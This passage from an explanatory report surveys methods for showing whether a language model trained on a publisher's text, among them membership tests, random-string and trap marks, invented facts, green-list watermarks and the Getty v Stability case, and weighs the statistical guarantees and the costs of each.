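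*Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2025) offers a different guarantee. Its method limits the expected share of false positives among the records it labels as training data. That suits someone sorting thousands of records who can tolerate some mistakes. A developer facing a single accusation would care more about the chance that this accusation is wrong.

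### What a small p-value leaves open

A p-value of 1 in 1,000 does not mean that the developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being innocent. It is the probability of such a high score if the developer is innocent. The probability of innocence also depends on how plausible the accusation was beforehand, and on the test's power, the probability of detecting the mark when the developer did train on marked data. For a positive test:

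odds of training after the test = odds before the test × power / false-positive rate

Suppose the publisher screens 10,000 models, of which 10 trained on its articles, using a test with 50% power and a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000. On average, it will catch five of the ten and accuse about ten innocent developers, so about two thirds of its accusations will be false. Suppose instead that it tests only the second developer's model, which repeats details that few other outlets printed, and that the publisher already thinks there is a 50% chance the model trained on its articles. A positive result then raises the odds of training to 500 to 1, so the chance that the developer is innocent is about 0.2%.

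### Where the proof fails

These calculations rule out only a chance match. They assume that the publisher drew the mark uniformly at random and that an innocent developer's model is independent of the draw.

Suppose a blogger copies one of the articles, including its number, and the second developer trains on the blog. The number may rank first even though the developer never used the publisher's copy. The test would then be right to reject the null hypothesis that nothing in the developer's training corpus carried the mark. But if the null hypothesis is that the developer did not train on the publisher's own copy, rejecting it is a false positive, and k/|X| no longer bounds the probability of that error. Zhang and colleagues suggest hiding a meaningless string in the web page's code, where people are unlikely to read or repeat it. An invented fact is riskier because readers may find it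 interesting and repeat it.

A dishonest publisher could examine the model after training and claim to have drawn the number it ranks highest. This would produce a p-value of one in a million against any developer whose model ranks one number above all the others. A number honestly drawn at random after training would still satisfy the proof, but nobody else could tell whether it had been drawn or chosen, so the publisher needs proof of an earlier date, such as a timestamped commitment. Drawing several marks and reporting only the one that scores best is a milder version of the same error, and the publisher can correct for it by counting all the marks drawn.

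The draw may also be uneven. If employees make up the numbers, they may favour ones like 123456, which are also common on the web and so easy for a model to predict. Suppose ten such numbers each have a 1% chance of being picked and the model ranks them as its top ten. The false-positive rate is then 10%, instead of the 1 in 100,000 that an even draw would give. In general, if a mark counts as detected when it ranks in the top k, the false-positive rate is at most k times the probability of the likeliest mark. Using a computer's random number generator prevents this problem, provided the alternatives come from the same process.

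### Replies from the defenders

Researchers have tried to repair dataset inference without planted marks. After failing with the blog posts, Zhao and colleagues trained a language model on some of the owner's passages and had it write new endings for others, which gave them text the suspect model could not have seen. Because generated text differs from human writing, they trained two classifiers to tell the real endings from the generated ones. One saw only the text, while the other also saw the suspect model's membership scores. If the second did better, they attributed the improvement to the suspect model's training on the owner's text. On the blog, this method gave p-values of 0.01 for posts used in training and 0.13 for unseen posts. It was also correct on 16 parts of the Pile at a threshold of 0.05.

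Some of those results were close. On unseen text from the question-and-answer network StackExchange, the second classifier still did better, with a p-value of 0.06. A large model's loss may help distinguish human from generated text in ways that a small text classifier misses, even if the large model never trained on either. The method also doesn't solve the Harry Potter problem.

*Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (Even, Berenfeld and colleagues, 2026) corrects for differences between old and new documents as a medical statistician would correct for differences between patients who chose a treatment and patients who did not. It gives more weight to the unseen documents that most resemble the training documents. One experiment trained a model on titles of White House press statements from the Biden administration and used titles from the second Trump administration as the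 unseen group. The correction lowered the membership score from above 0.95 to about 0.6, close to the result for unseen Biden titles.

This procedure answers the complaint that membership tests look better than they are, provided the two groups overlap enough to contain comparable documents. It is less useful to the publisher because it estimates an average effect over documents already known to be in the training set, and Even and colleagues note that effects on individual documents are unidentifiable.

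*Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) accounts more fully for variation between models by comparing a suspect model with reference models. Its evaluation includes 20 publicly available models that did not train on the target data. Testing 20 models can reveal that a method often makes false accusations, but it cannot establish a false-accusation rate anywhere near as low as 1 in 100,000.

The reply that comes closest to meeting the objection uses random strings already in the data. In *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models*, Rossi, Marek and colleagues (2026) look for strings such as hashes, the random-looking codes that software computes from files. For each string they generate 127 others of the same kind, then check whether the model tends to rank the real ones unusually high or low. With 100 real strings per test, all 31 tests on training data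 gave p-values of 0.0031 or less, and the seven tests on unseen data gave p-values from 0.066 to 0.96.

This rank test uses marks that nobody had to plant, so it can work on models that already exist. It is just as sensitive as a test with planted marks to differences between the real strings and the ones generated for comparison. Rossi and colleagues got false positives when their generated strings differed in details such as capital letters. Programmers also copy hashes from one site to another, so a positive result may show only that the model's developer trained on some page containing the same hashes. News articles may contain few such strings.

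Membership tests often detect more than watermark tests. Kirchenbauer and colleagues ran loss-based tests and a watermark test on the same collections. The loss-based tests separated trained from untrained models almost perfectly, including when the watermark test failed. But they needed either documents from the same distribution that were known to be absent from the training data or a pool of reference models, and they did not provide a false-positive rate without such assumptions.

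### When the test finds nothing

In the same experiments, a mark that appeared once during training and made up about 0.005% of the training text produced scores no higher than those of clean models. The publisher's articles would make up about one-fiftieth of that share in a ten-trillion-token corpus. Wei and colleagues could reliably detect hashes in BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, only if the hashes occurred at least 90 times in its training data.

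If a test has 5% power, a developer that trained on the articles will get a negative result 95% of the time, and one that didn't will almost always get one too. A publisher that put the probability of training at 50% before a negative result should still put it at about 49% afterwards. With 99% power, the same result would lower it to about 1%. Rossi and colleagues therefore call a large p-value inconclusive.

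The publisher can calculate the false-positive rate from its own random draw, but power, the chance of detecting a mark that the model was trained on, depends on the size of the model, how often the mark appeared in training, and what the developer did to the data. A stricter threshold also lowers power. To estimate power, the publisher would have to train comparable models on marked articles, guessing the details that the developer keeps private. Without that estimate, a negative result doesn't show that the developer left the articles out.

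## Marks that a model memorises: random strings, trap sentences and invented facts

The simplest dataset watermark is an unpredictable piece of text repeated throughout the collection. Suppose the publisher draws each character of a string at random from a set of 100. A model that has not trained on the string cannot predict the next character from the earlier ones. It does best by giving each character a probability of one hundredth, which results in an average loss of 4.6 per character.

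Training on the string lowers that loss, because each batch that contains the string shifts the parameters so that each character becomes slightly more probable after the ones before it. Later batches without the string shift the parameters in other directions, and the loss on the string gradually rises again. The model memorises the string if new copies appear often enough to outpace this forgetting. Its loss on the string is then far lower than its loss on other strings drawn the same way, and the rank test is designed to detect this difference.

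### String length and number of copies

Wei and colleagues measured how the design of a mark affects its strength. They added one random string to the end of every document in a collection, mixed the collection into 100 million tokens from the Pile, and trained 70-million-parameter models on the mixture for one pass. The strings were 10 to 80 characters long, and the collections contained 1 to 1,024 documents.

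Adding documents lowered the loss on the string, but the gains were small beyond about 200 documents, because a loss cannot fall below zero. Lengthening the string helps in another way. The detector averages the loss over all the characters, and an average over many characters varies less from one random string to the next. Suppose the losses on n characters are independent, each with standard deviation s, and training lowers the average loss by d. The Z-score is then

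Z = d / (s/√n) = √n × d/s

Lengthening the string from 10 characters to 80 would multiply Z by √8, or about 2.8, although this is an approximation because the losses are not fully independent. An owner with a few hundred documents can therefore still strengthen the mark by using a longer string after extra copies have stopped helping.

### Lookalike letters and interference between owners

Readers will notice a random string at the end of an article unless the publisher hides it. Wei and colleagues' other mark is invisible. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes letters from different alphabets that look identical on screen, such as the Latin and Cyrillic versions of "a". The researchers chose 28 characters to swap for their lookalikes. In one version of the mark, a coin toss decides whether each swap is made throughout the collection, which allows 2²⁸, or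 about 268 million, different marks.

A stronger version uses a separate set of coin tosses for every distinct word. A word has 2.5 replaceable letters on average, and a collection of 256 documents contains about 118,000 distinct words, so this mark consists of nearly 300,000 coin tosses. The software that splits text into tokens breaks a respelled word into rare fragments. A model trained on the collection predicts those fragments better than the fragments of other possible spellings. The word-by-word mark was about as strong as a random string of 20 characters.

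Wei and colleagues also tested up to 16 owners each marking 256 documents with their own secret. Random strings hardly affected one another, because there are so many possible strings that memorising 15 others does not change how well the model predicts a typical alternative. The lookalike marks did weaken one another. A word with three replaceable letters has only eight spellings, so with enough owners most of them appear somewhere in the training data. The model then learns to predict the alternatives too, and the true spelling stands out less. This reduces the power of the test but does not raise its false-positive rate.

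### Larger corpora and larger models

A mark that is detectable in a corpus of 100 million tokens may be undetectable in a commercial corpus. Wei and colleagues put an 80-character string in 256 documents and enlarged the corpus to as much as 12 billion tokens. As the corpus grew, a 70-million-parameter model's loss on the string rose and the mark weakened. The loss of a 410-million-parameter model barely changed. The mark stayed strong when they enlarged both the corpus and the model about sixfold.

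To study a much larger model, the researchers needed strings that were already repeated in its training data. They used hashes, some of which recur in code and error messages. The corpus behind BLOOM, the model with 176 billion parameters, is mostly public, so they could count how often it contained each hash they found on StackExchange. They then compared BLOOM's loss on each hash with its loss on random strings of the same length.

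The figure of 90 occurrences for reliable detection is a rough estimate from this comparison. It uses a threshold of two standard deviations, which allows a false-positive rate of up to 5%, far too high for an accusation. Some long hashes did much better, including one of 128 characters that scored 10 standard deviations after only 12 occurrences. Hashes of 32 characters scored strongly only after more than 100. Two long hashes scored poorly despite many occurrences, and the researchers found that both were repeated many times within one document. Copies spread over many documents reach the model in more separate batches. The smaller BLOOM model, with 7 billion parameters, memorised only the most repeated hashes.

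A natural experiment cannot separate the effect of repetition from other differences between popular and obscure hashes. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) instead inserted texts at random. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens, and added book passages, biographies and test questions up to 256 times each. For the same number of copies, memorisation was weaker in the larger corpus. The larger model needed fewer copies to memorise a text. Inserting different kinds of text together had little effect on how well the model memorised each kind.

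The timing of the copies also mattered. When the researchers inserted the texts only during the first quarter of training, the finished 1-billion-parameter model had not memorised them. Inserting them only in the last quarter produced stronger memorisation than spreading them throughout. A publisher cannot control the order in which a developer uses its articles, so tests on two developers' models trained on the same marked collection could give very different results.

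### Copyright traps

In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) tested longer marks on a model built for real use. They worked with the team behind CroissantLLM, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on 3 trillion tokens of English, French and code. A small model trained on so much text memorises little. Two existing membership tests did barely better than guessing on ordinary books from the training data.

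The researchers put a different trap sequence into each of 7,500 public-domain books. Most of the traps were 25 to 100 tokens of text generated by the language model Llama 2. They inserted each trap up to 1,000 times at random points in its book, and CroissantLLM was trained on each copy twice. The detector divided CroissantLLM's loss on a trap by Llama 2's loss on it, which corrects for some traps being easier to predict than others.

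They report detection as an AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that the detector ranks a trap from the training data above an unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

| Length of trap | 1 copy | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 0.490 | 0.515 | 0.524 | 0.557 |
| 50 tokens | 0.510 | 0.506 | 0.521 | 0.627 |
| 100 tokens | 0.550 | 0.552 | 0.639 | 0.748 |

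The best AUC, 0.748, is weak evidence about any single book. If the scores of seen and unseen traps followed normal curves of equal width, this AUC would put their averages about 0.95 standard deviations apart. A test with a false-positive rate of 5% would detect about 24% of the trained books, and one with a rate of 1 in 1,000 would detect fewer than 2%.

A trap that is too weak to be useful for one book could still be useful to a publisher with many, because the publisher can combine the books' scores. If the scores are independent, using 25 books, each with its own trap, would increase the separation between the averages by a factor of √25, to about 4.7 standard deviations. The test would then detect training about 95% of the time at a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000.

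Putting all the copies in one book may have weakened the traps. The average book had 98,000 tokens, and 1,000 copies of a 100-token trap would roughly double its length. CroissantLLM trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens, so each sequence from such a book would hold about ten copies. A model can often predict a later copy from an earlier one in the same sequence, so it learns little from the later copy. The BLOOM hashes whose copies were concentrated in one document also scored poorly, which fits this explanation.

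Traps with less predictable text were easier to detect. For the longest and most repeated traps, the AUC rose from about 0.65 for text that Llama 2 predicted well to about 0.8 for text it predicted poorly. But unusual text is also easier for a developer to notice. Repeating a real 50-token excerpt from a book 100 times had no detectable effect, with an AUC of 0.492.

### Invented facts

Random strings and traps depend on repeating the same characters. Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, repeat a false fact in different words. They made the mark in four steps:

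1. They chose a category, such as food, and had a language model invent a plausible name, "Heritage Pie".
2. They chose attributes for it, such as its country of origin and main ingredients, and had the model list 50 real possibilities for each.
3. They drew one possibility at random from each list. Heritage Pie came from Argentina and contained pheasant, okra and papaya.
4. They had another model write many different documents describing the pie.

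The test compares the suspect model's loss on the chosen facts with its loss on 1,000 other combinations, such as a Heritage Pie from France made with turkey. If each of the four attributes comes from a list of 50, there are 50⁴, or 6.25 million, possible pies, and a clean model has at most a 1 in 6.25 million chance of giving the chosen one the lowest loss of them all.

Cui and colleagues trained models with 160 million parameters on 100 million tokens plus the marked documents. With 256 marked documents, the loss on the planted facts was at least 1.7 standard deviations below average, enough for a false-positive rate of about 5%. Adding attributes strengthened the mark. Enlarging the corpus to a billion tokens weakened it, as did varying the wording, though the effect of wording shrank as the number of marked documents grew.

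The Hubble models independently support the idea that a model can learn a fact from varied wording. Some were trained on paraphrased biographies instead of exact copies. With many repetitions, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases was better at recalling personal details from a name alone. However, training on paraphrases of test questions did not help the models answer the original questions.

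Varied wording also makes the mark harder to filter out. Cui and colleagues planted 25 documents about the pie in a 10-million-token sample and compared them with repeated random strings and repeated passages of ordinary English. A standard filter that deletes long exact repeats removed about half the repeated passages but missed the documents about the pie and the random strings, which had only 10 characters. A second standard filter, which looks for nearly identical documents, missed all three marks. Other researchers have made traps whose copies differ slightly, also to make them harder to filter out.

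The researchers then designed a filter to find marks. It counted how often each short run of words occurred and measured how well another model predicted that run. Random strings and repeated passages stood out from normal text, but the documents about the pie did not. This is good evidence that documents like these can get past filters that look for odd wording or repetition. But a developer could look for other signs, for example a dish that 25 documents describe and no other source mentions.

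Cui and colleagues used OLMo-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model already trained on 2.5 trillion tokens, to test whether the mark would survive later training. They trained it on another 100 million tokens and 1,000 documents about the pie. Its loss on the true facts was then 5.4 standard deviations below average, and it was still 4.6 below after they fine-tuned the model to answer trivia questions.

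Cui and colleagues present this as a stand-in for training a large model from scratch, but their set-up makes the mark easier to memorise. The documents made up about half a percent of the last text used to train the model before fine-tuning, and the Hubble models memorised text best when it came late in training. The result therefore applies more to a developer that adds the publisher's articles late in training than to one that mixes them into a huge general corpus.

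Invented facts have a clear advantage over strings and traps because the owner can test for them by asking the model questions, without access to its probabilities. Cui and colleagues asked the fine-tuned model about each attribute 100 times. The answer contained the right word 76.5% of the time, 15.8 standard deviations above the average for randomly chosen attributes. An owner would have to run this test with web search turned off, because a search could find the planted pages.

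### Getty's watermark in Stable Diffusion

A model can also reproduce a mark that nobody designed to survive training. Getty Images, a company that licenses photographs, covers the pictures on its websites with a grey translucent banner showing its name or that of its subsidiary iStock. Customers who buy a licence get a copy without the banner. After the image generator Stable Diffusion came out in 2022, users found distorted versions of the banner in pictures it made. One user who asked for a Japanese temple garden reported something like Getty's banner on half of the results.

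Getty sued Stability AI, the company behind the generator, in London. The High Court's judgment in *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025) records that the experts on both sides agreed that the model reproduced the visible watermark because it had trained on images carrying it. They thought the banner had probably been on many different pictures in the training data. If the model had trained repeatedly on only one marked picture, it would have memorised the whole picture. In the same way, a random string added to many different articles is the only thing those articles share.

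A model is very unlikely to produce a company's name and logo by accident, so Getty could connect the banner with its pictures without a secret key or a rank test. But developers can easily filter out images with a visible mark, and they had begun to do so while training the early versions. For two later versions, Getty's side made 2,600 attempts to produce the banner and failed every time, though other experiments produced it four times. The experts agreed that even the best filter would miss some marked images.

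The Getty watermark was better evidence of training on Getty's images than of where Stability had obtained them. In March 2023, the watermark appeared in a picture from an unreleased version of Stability's model. A message in Stability's internal chat suggested that the team had removed Getty's images but that people had copied some of them to Pinterest. The watermark could not have come from the licensed copies, which do not carry it.

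The banner did not settle the copyright dispute either. Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training had taken place in the United Kingdom. Stability admitted that about 12.3 million of Getty's images and other items were in one of the public datasets at issue, but the judge, Joanna Smith, declined to decide how many the model had trained on. She noted that no evidence showed how the number of marked training images related to the number of marked outputs.

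In November 2025 the judge ruled that some early versions of the generator had infringed Getty's and iStock's trade marks by reproducing them. She called these findings "historic and extremely limited in scope". She rejected the remaining copyright claim, that the model itself was an "infringing copy" of Getty's pictures, because the model did not store or reproduce them. Tobitt (2025) reports in *Getty vs Stability AI ruling is ‘damp squib’* that Getty received permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy". The appeal was due before the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

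### Repetitions, readers and stealth

A larger corpus weakens a mark, so the number of copies means little without the corpus size. The table below compares the text marks by the number of training tokens per appearance of the mark.

| Mark | Size of model (parameters) | Appearances in training | Tokens per appearance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | 160 million | 256 documents in 100 million tokens | 390,000 | 1.7 standard deviations or more |
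| Random string, 80 characters | 410 million | 256 in 12 billion | 47 million | Strong detection |
| Trap, 100 tokens | 1.3 billion | 2,000 in 3 trillion | 1.5 billion | AUC of 0.75 |
| Hashes in general | 176 billion | 90 in 366 billion | 4 billion | 2 standard deviations |
| One hash of 128 characters | 176 billion | 12 in 366 billion | 30 billion | 10 standard deviations |

If the publisher put the same string in all 10,000 of its articles, the string would appear once per billion tokens in a ten-trillion-token corpus. That is about four times as often as the hashes that BLOOM memorised reliably, but only slightly more often than the traps that left a faint trace in CroissantLLM. The publisher therefore has a reasonable chance of detecting a long string in a very large model, if the developer leaves it in the training data, and a much poorer chance in a small one.

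This estimate extrapolates beyond the evidence. The Hubble experiments, which show most directly that frequency matters, stop at 8 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens, while Meta trained its Llama 3 models on 15 trillion tokens. BLOOM is large enough, but the hashes in its training data were not part of a controlled experiment.

The publisher also has to consider how a mark affects its readers. On a website, it can hide a random string or a trap sentence in the page's code. Meeus and colleagues hid a trap sentence in an invisible page element, and a standard web crawler picked it up. Lookalike letters need no hiding, but a reader who searches for a word with normal spelling will not find a version with swapped letters.

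Cui and colleagues also propose hiding their invented facts in web pages. They argue that this would harm data quality only for scrapers who should not be taking the text. The argument does not work for a licensed corpus, because the licensee receives the articles as data files, with no page code to hide anything in, and has paid for accurate news. A random string might pass as an article's reference number, but the licensee could easily delete that field when preparing the text for training. An invented fact inside an article would be harder to remove, but it would make the article inaccurate.

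Marking the wording of the articles avoids both problems. In *Perturb Your Data*, Shetty, Haque and colleagues (2025) mark each text by choosing among paraphrases of it, and report reliable detection when the marked text makes up less than 0.001% of the training corpus.

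## Marks spread thinly across a whole corpus

Marking the wording of every article resembles spread-spectrum marking. NEC's method slightly changed a thousand coefficients of a picture and detected the mark by adding up how well the changes matched a secret pattern. A wording mark biases thousands or millions of word choices, and the publisher also relies on the total because no single choice is evidence by itself.

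### A secret direction in image features

Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2020), in *Radioactive data*, built such a mark for image classifiers, which are models that sort pictures into classes. A classifier learns to ignore any pattern that does not help it tell the classes apart, so they used a mark that differs from class to class instead of an ordinary image watermark. The classifier retains this mark because it helps distinguish the classes. Getty's banner survived training because an image generator, unlike a classifier, has to learn how whole pictures look.

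A classifier turns each picture into a list of numbers, its features. It also has a list of weights, w, of the same length for each class, and it picks the class whose weights give the largest dot product with the features. The owner draws a random direction u for each class as the key. The owner uses its own classifier to alter the pixels of that class's pictures very slightly, so that their features shift along u. Training on these pictures builds w partly from their features, so w tilts towards u too.

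The detector measures the cosine of the angle between u and w, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If the developer never used the marked pictures, u is independent of w, and the cosine has mean 0 and variance 1/d, where d is the number of features. The classifier ResNet-18 has 512 features, which gives a standard deviation of 0.044, so a cosine of 0.2 or more would occur by chance about three times in a million. Evidence adds up across classes, so an average cosine of only 0.01 over 1,000 classes would be seven standard deviations above zero.

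A newly trained network arranges its features in its own way, so the detector cannot compare u with its weights directly. Sablayrolles and colleagues run unmarked pictures through both the new network and the one used for marking, then fit a linear map from one network's features to the other's. This is much like undoing a picture's rotation before looking for a mark in it.

Sablayrolles and colleagues trained classifiers from scratch on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million pictures in 1,000 classes. With 1% of the pictures marked, the p-value for a ResNet-18 was about 1 in 10,000, and accuracy hardly changed. Cropping the pictures at random during training strengthened the mark. With 2% marked, the p-value was 0.02 with a fixed central crop and below 10⁻¹² with random crops. They suggest that the network treats the crops as different pictures, all with features that point along u.

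This test requires the classifier's weights. An owner who can see only the model's loss can check whether it is lower on marked pictures than on unmarked ones, but that worked only when marked pictures made up about 20% of the training set or more. An owner who can see the full output probabilities can train a copy that imitates the suspect model and examine the copy's weights, which revealed the mark when 2% of the training set was marked. Sablayrolles and colleagues call their method a proof of concept that works only against developers who take no special steps to defeat it. Someone who analysed the features would probably find the secret directions.

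### Green words

Green-list marking creates a similar tilt in text. Kirchenbauer and others introduced it in 2023 to recognise machine-written text, and several dataset marks adapt it. Before the model picks each token, software combines the preceding tokens with a secret key to produce a random-looking number. It uses that number to split the vocabulary into a green list, containing a share γ of all tokens, and a red list. The software then adds a constant δ to the score of every green token before the model converts scores into probabilities, which multiplies the odds of picking a green token by e^δ.

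The effect is largest where several words are plausible. If green and red tokens are equally likely, a δ of 1 raises the chance of a green one from 50% to 73%. Suppose instead that the next word is a surname and the model gives the correct one a probability of 99.9%. If that name is red and all the alternatives are green, a δ of 1 raises the chance of a wrong name from 0.1% to 0.3%. A δ of 4 raises it to about 5%, so a strong mark can introduce factual errors.

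The detector recomputes the lists with the key and counts the green tokens. If G of T tokens are green, the score is

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The numerator is the number of green tokens beyond what chance would give, and the denominator is the standard deviation of that number. Suppose that half of all tokens are green on average, but 51% of the tokens in a text are green.

- Over 1,000 tokens, z = (510 − 500)/15.8 = 0.63. An unmarked text would score that high about a quarter of the time.
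- Over 100,000 tokens, z = (51,000 − 50,000)/158 = 6.3. An unmarked text would score that high about once in eight billion times.

The score grows with the square root of the number of tokens, so over the ten million tokens in the publisher's 10,000 articles, a share of 50.08% would be enough for a z of 5.

The formula assumes that each token is an independent coin toss. A stock phrase repeated 500 times breaks that assumption, because the same words produce the same lists every time. Detectors therefore count each combination of preceding tokens only once.

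### How a model picks up the bias

A model trained on green-list text learns which tokens tend to follow which, so its own predictions lean towards the green lists. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), by Tom Sander and colleagues, calls this effect radioactivity and uses it to test whether a developer has fine-tuned a model on another model's watermarked output. In one such experiment, described in *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025), a Llama 2 model generated pairs of instructions and answers, with δ set to 3 and a quarter of the vocabulary green. The researchers then fine-tuned a second model on six mixtures containing from 0 to 100% watermarked pairs. Sander and colleagues concluded that watermarked text makes such fine-tuning detectable with high confidence, while unwatermarked text is hard to trace in realistic conditions.

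A publisher can use the same effect by having a watermarked model paraphrase its articles. In 2025, Sander and colleagues did this with benchmark questions and detected the mark in what they call reading mode. The detector gives the suspect model the marked text up to each position and checks whether the most likely next token is green. This keeps the model in the contexts it trained on, whereas text it writes freely soon departs from them.

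*Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, by Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang, compares reading mode with scoring text that the model wrote freely. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 1,000 marked questions from each of three benchmarks. Reading mode gave median p-values of about 10⁻⁸ or lower, while scoring the model's own text gave p-values from 0.06 to 0.41. On a 3-billion-parameter model, even reading mode gave p-values from 0.02 to 0.16.

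### Tests that compare losses

Another way to look for the mark is to check whether the model predicts the published wording better than it predicts some other wording. Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi (2025), in *STAMP Your Content*, have a language model paraphrase each document several times, each time with a different green-list key. The owner publishes one version and keeps the others private. For each document i, the test takes the difference dᵢ between the suspect model's perplexity on the published version and its average perplexity on the private ones. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token.) The test statistic is

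t = d̄ / (s/√n)

where d̄ is the average difference, s is the standard deviation of the differences, and n is the number of documents. A strongly negative t means that the model finds the published versions unusually easy to predict. Comparing versions of the same document removes the large differences in difficulty between one document and the next.

Rastogi and colleagues further trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 6.7 billion tokens, including marked versions of four benchmarks. Each benchmark appeared once and made up less than 0.001% of the text. The p-values ranged from 0.0007 to 0.000007. Without pairing, they rose to between 0.02 and 0.14. Paraphrases without a watermark gave p-values from 0.001 to 0.02, so most of the evidence comes from having private versions to compare, and the green lists strengthen it. Rastogi and colleagues think the watermark helps because it makes the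 text less predictable, and models memorise unpredictable text better.

Comparing the owner's original articles with machine paraphrases is not a reliable test of training, because language models tend to assign higher probability to machine-written text whether or not they trained on it. A simple word-counting classifier could usually distinguish originals from paraphrases, but not paraphrases made with different keys.

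STAMP's own checks on clean models found no false positives. Huang and colleagues tested it more thoroughly, using 1,000 random sets of keys on each of several clean models. At a nominal false-positive rate of 5%, they measured 15.8% on one benchmark. The t-test assumes that the average difference is zero for a clean model. That holds on average over all possible keys, but an owner who uses one set of keys for the whole collection may by chance publish the easier version throughout. STAMP also trims extreme differences before the test, which biased every result towards false accusation. Choosing the published version at random, separately for each document, would fix the problem of unlucky keys because the luck would average out over the collection. Rastogi and colleagues' design allows this.

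In *Perturb Your Data*, Shetty and colleagues propose SPECTRA, in which a large model writes ten paraphrases of each document. A separate model that has not trained on the text scores the original and each paraphrase by how surprising their least expected tokens are, and the owner publishes a paraphrase that scores close to the original. A model trained on the published version should score it differently, so the test compares the ratio of the published version's score to the original's in the suspect model with the same ratio in the scoring model. The method needs no private copies and no control over how the paraphraser picks tokens.

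Shetty and colleagues trained a 410-million-parameter model further on 5 billion tokens and tested four collections of 500 documents. The p-values ranged from 2 × 10⁻¹² to 3 × 10⁻⁶⁰. These are not the chances of a false accusation, because the test assumes that a clean model, one not trained on the marked text, would produce the same ratio as the scoring model. Before the model was trained on any marked text, the test gave p-values of 0.003 on one collection and 0.02 on two others. When the researchers picked paraphrases at random, one clean result fell to 0.00002. They accuse a model only when the p-value is below 0.0001, which is a sensible precaution, but the method doesn't guarantee that clean models will stay above that threshold.

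*LexiMark* (German, Antebi and colleagues, 2025) strengthens ordinary membership inference by replacing the rarest words in each sentence, up to five, with even rarer synonyms, such as "sluggish" for "lazy". A model is more likely to memorise these surprising words. On extracts from books, the chance that a test ranks a training extract above an unseen one rose from 69% to 95% for one 6.9-billion-parameter model. With another model, six training extracts and six unseen ones were enough for an average p-value below 0.05, compared with 40 of each without the mark.

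LexiMark has no secret key, so its result can't be ranked against results for alternative keys. Its test still needs comparison documents that the model has not trained on, so its false-positive rate is as uncertain as that of ordinary membership inference.

### Tests that need only the model's answers

*Leave No TRACE* describes a test that works on text alone, since many commercial services don't return probabilities. The owner rewrites the collection with SynthID-Text, a Google DeepMind watermark that chooses each token through a small tournament. The rewriting model draws several candidate tokens from its usual probabilities, the key assigns each candidate a 0 or 1 in each round, and candidates with higher values advance. Averaged over all possible keys, every token keeps its original probability, but any one key favours some tokens, which makes the mark detectable.

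After the suspect model has been fine-tuned, the owner sends it questions from the collection and scores its answers with the key. The detector discards tokens that a separate model could predict confidently, because the watermark has little influence where only one word fits. Across three models and four datasets, 10 of the 12 p-values were below 1 in 100 million, and the other two were 0.03 and 0.05.

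Huang and colleagues got weaker results on benchmarks of 1,000 questions, where TRACE reached a p-value below 0.05 in 36 of 60 runs. The best share of tokens to keep varied with the model and the dataset. The original paper does not fix one share for all uses, and each share an owner tries counts as another test.

Huang and colleagues' own method places the watermark in how often certain words appear together. The owner randomly draws 250 pairs of fairly common words as the key. GPT-5 then lightly edits the questions so that more of them contain both words of a pair. To test a model, the owner asks it 20,000 times to write a question and measures how strongly the words in each pair are associated in the output, compared with the original data. The owner then counts the pairs that exceed a fixed threshold.

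The p-value is the chance that 250 pairs drawn at random would include at least as many above the threshold as the key does. If 5% of all candidate pairs exceed the threshold, a random key would contain 12.5 such pairs on average, and 25 or more about once in 1,200 draws. As in the rank test, this reasoning holds for any model whose answers are independent of the key. The prompt can't reveal the key, because the request to write a question contains none of the marked text.

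The method gave a p-value below 0.05 in 58 of 60 runs on four fine-tuned models. When marked text made up 3.3% of the fine-tuning tokens, the median p-value was below 0.05 for all four models, and at 0.7% it was still below 0.05 for the two largest. If the publisher's articles made up a tenth of the second developer's fine-tuning data, the test would have a good chance of detecting them. Huang and colleagues did not try the method at pretraining scale.

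### What the marks cost the text

Researchers measure damage to the text in different ways, so the figures below are not directly comparable.

| Method | Change to the text | How well the text survived |
|---|---|---|
| STAMP | Full paraphrase | Authors wanted edits to 12 of 40 paraphrased abstracts |
| SPECTRA | Full paraphrase | 98% of documents scored at least 4 out of 5 for meaning, 74% for structure |
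| TRACE | Full paraphrase | 84% of questions on one benchmark kept their correct answer |
| Word pairs | A few words per question | 96% of questions on the same benchmark kept their correct answer |
| LexiMark | Up to five synonyms per sentence | 89% of book extracts passed a similarity check |

The TRACE figure comes from Huang and colleagues. They made the paraphrases with a small Llama model, whereas GPT-5 edited the word pairs. Part of the gap between 84% and 96% may come from this difference in models.

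Automatic scores can overstate the quality of a paraphrase. STAMP's paraphrases scored between 0.83 and 0.95 on a standard measure of similarity in meaning, above the 0.76 typical of paraphrases by people. But when researchers saw paraphrases of their own abstracts, they wanted changes to 30% of them. At that rate, the publisher's editors would have to correct 3,000 of its 10,000 articles.

Small edits can also change what a text claims. One of Huang and colleagues' edits put the phrase "found by scientists" into a question about what keeps the Moon in orbit. This is harmless in a quiz, but in a news report it would add a source that the reporter never had. German and colleagues warn similarly about replacing "discussed" with "argued" in a sentence about a board meeting. LexiMark can be restricted to closer synonyms, which raised the share of extracts that passed the similarity check to 99.9%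 but lowered the detection score from 96% to 89%.

### Repetition counts for more than volume

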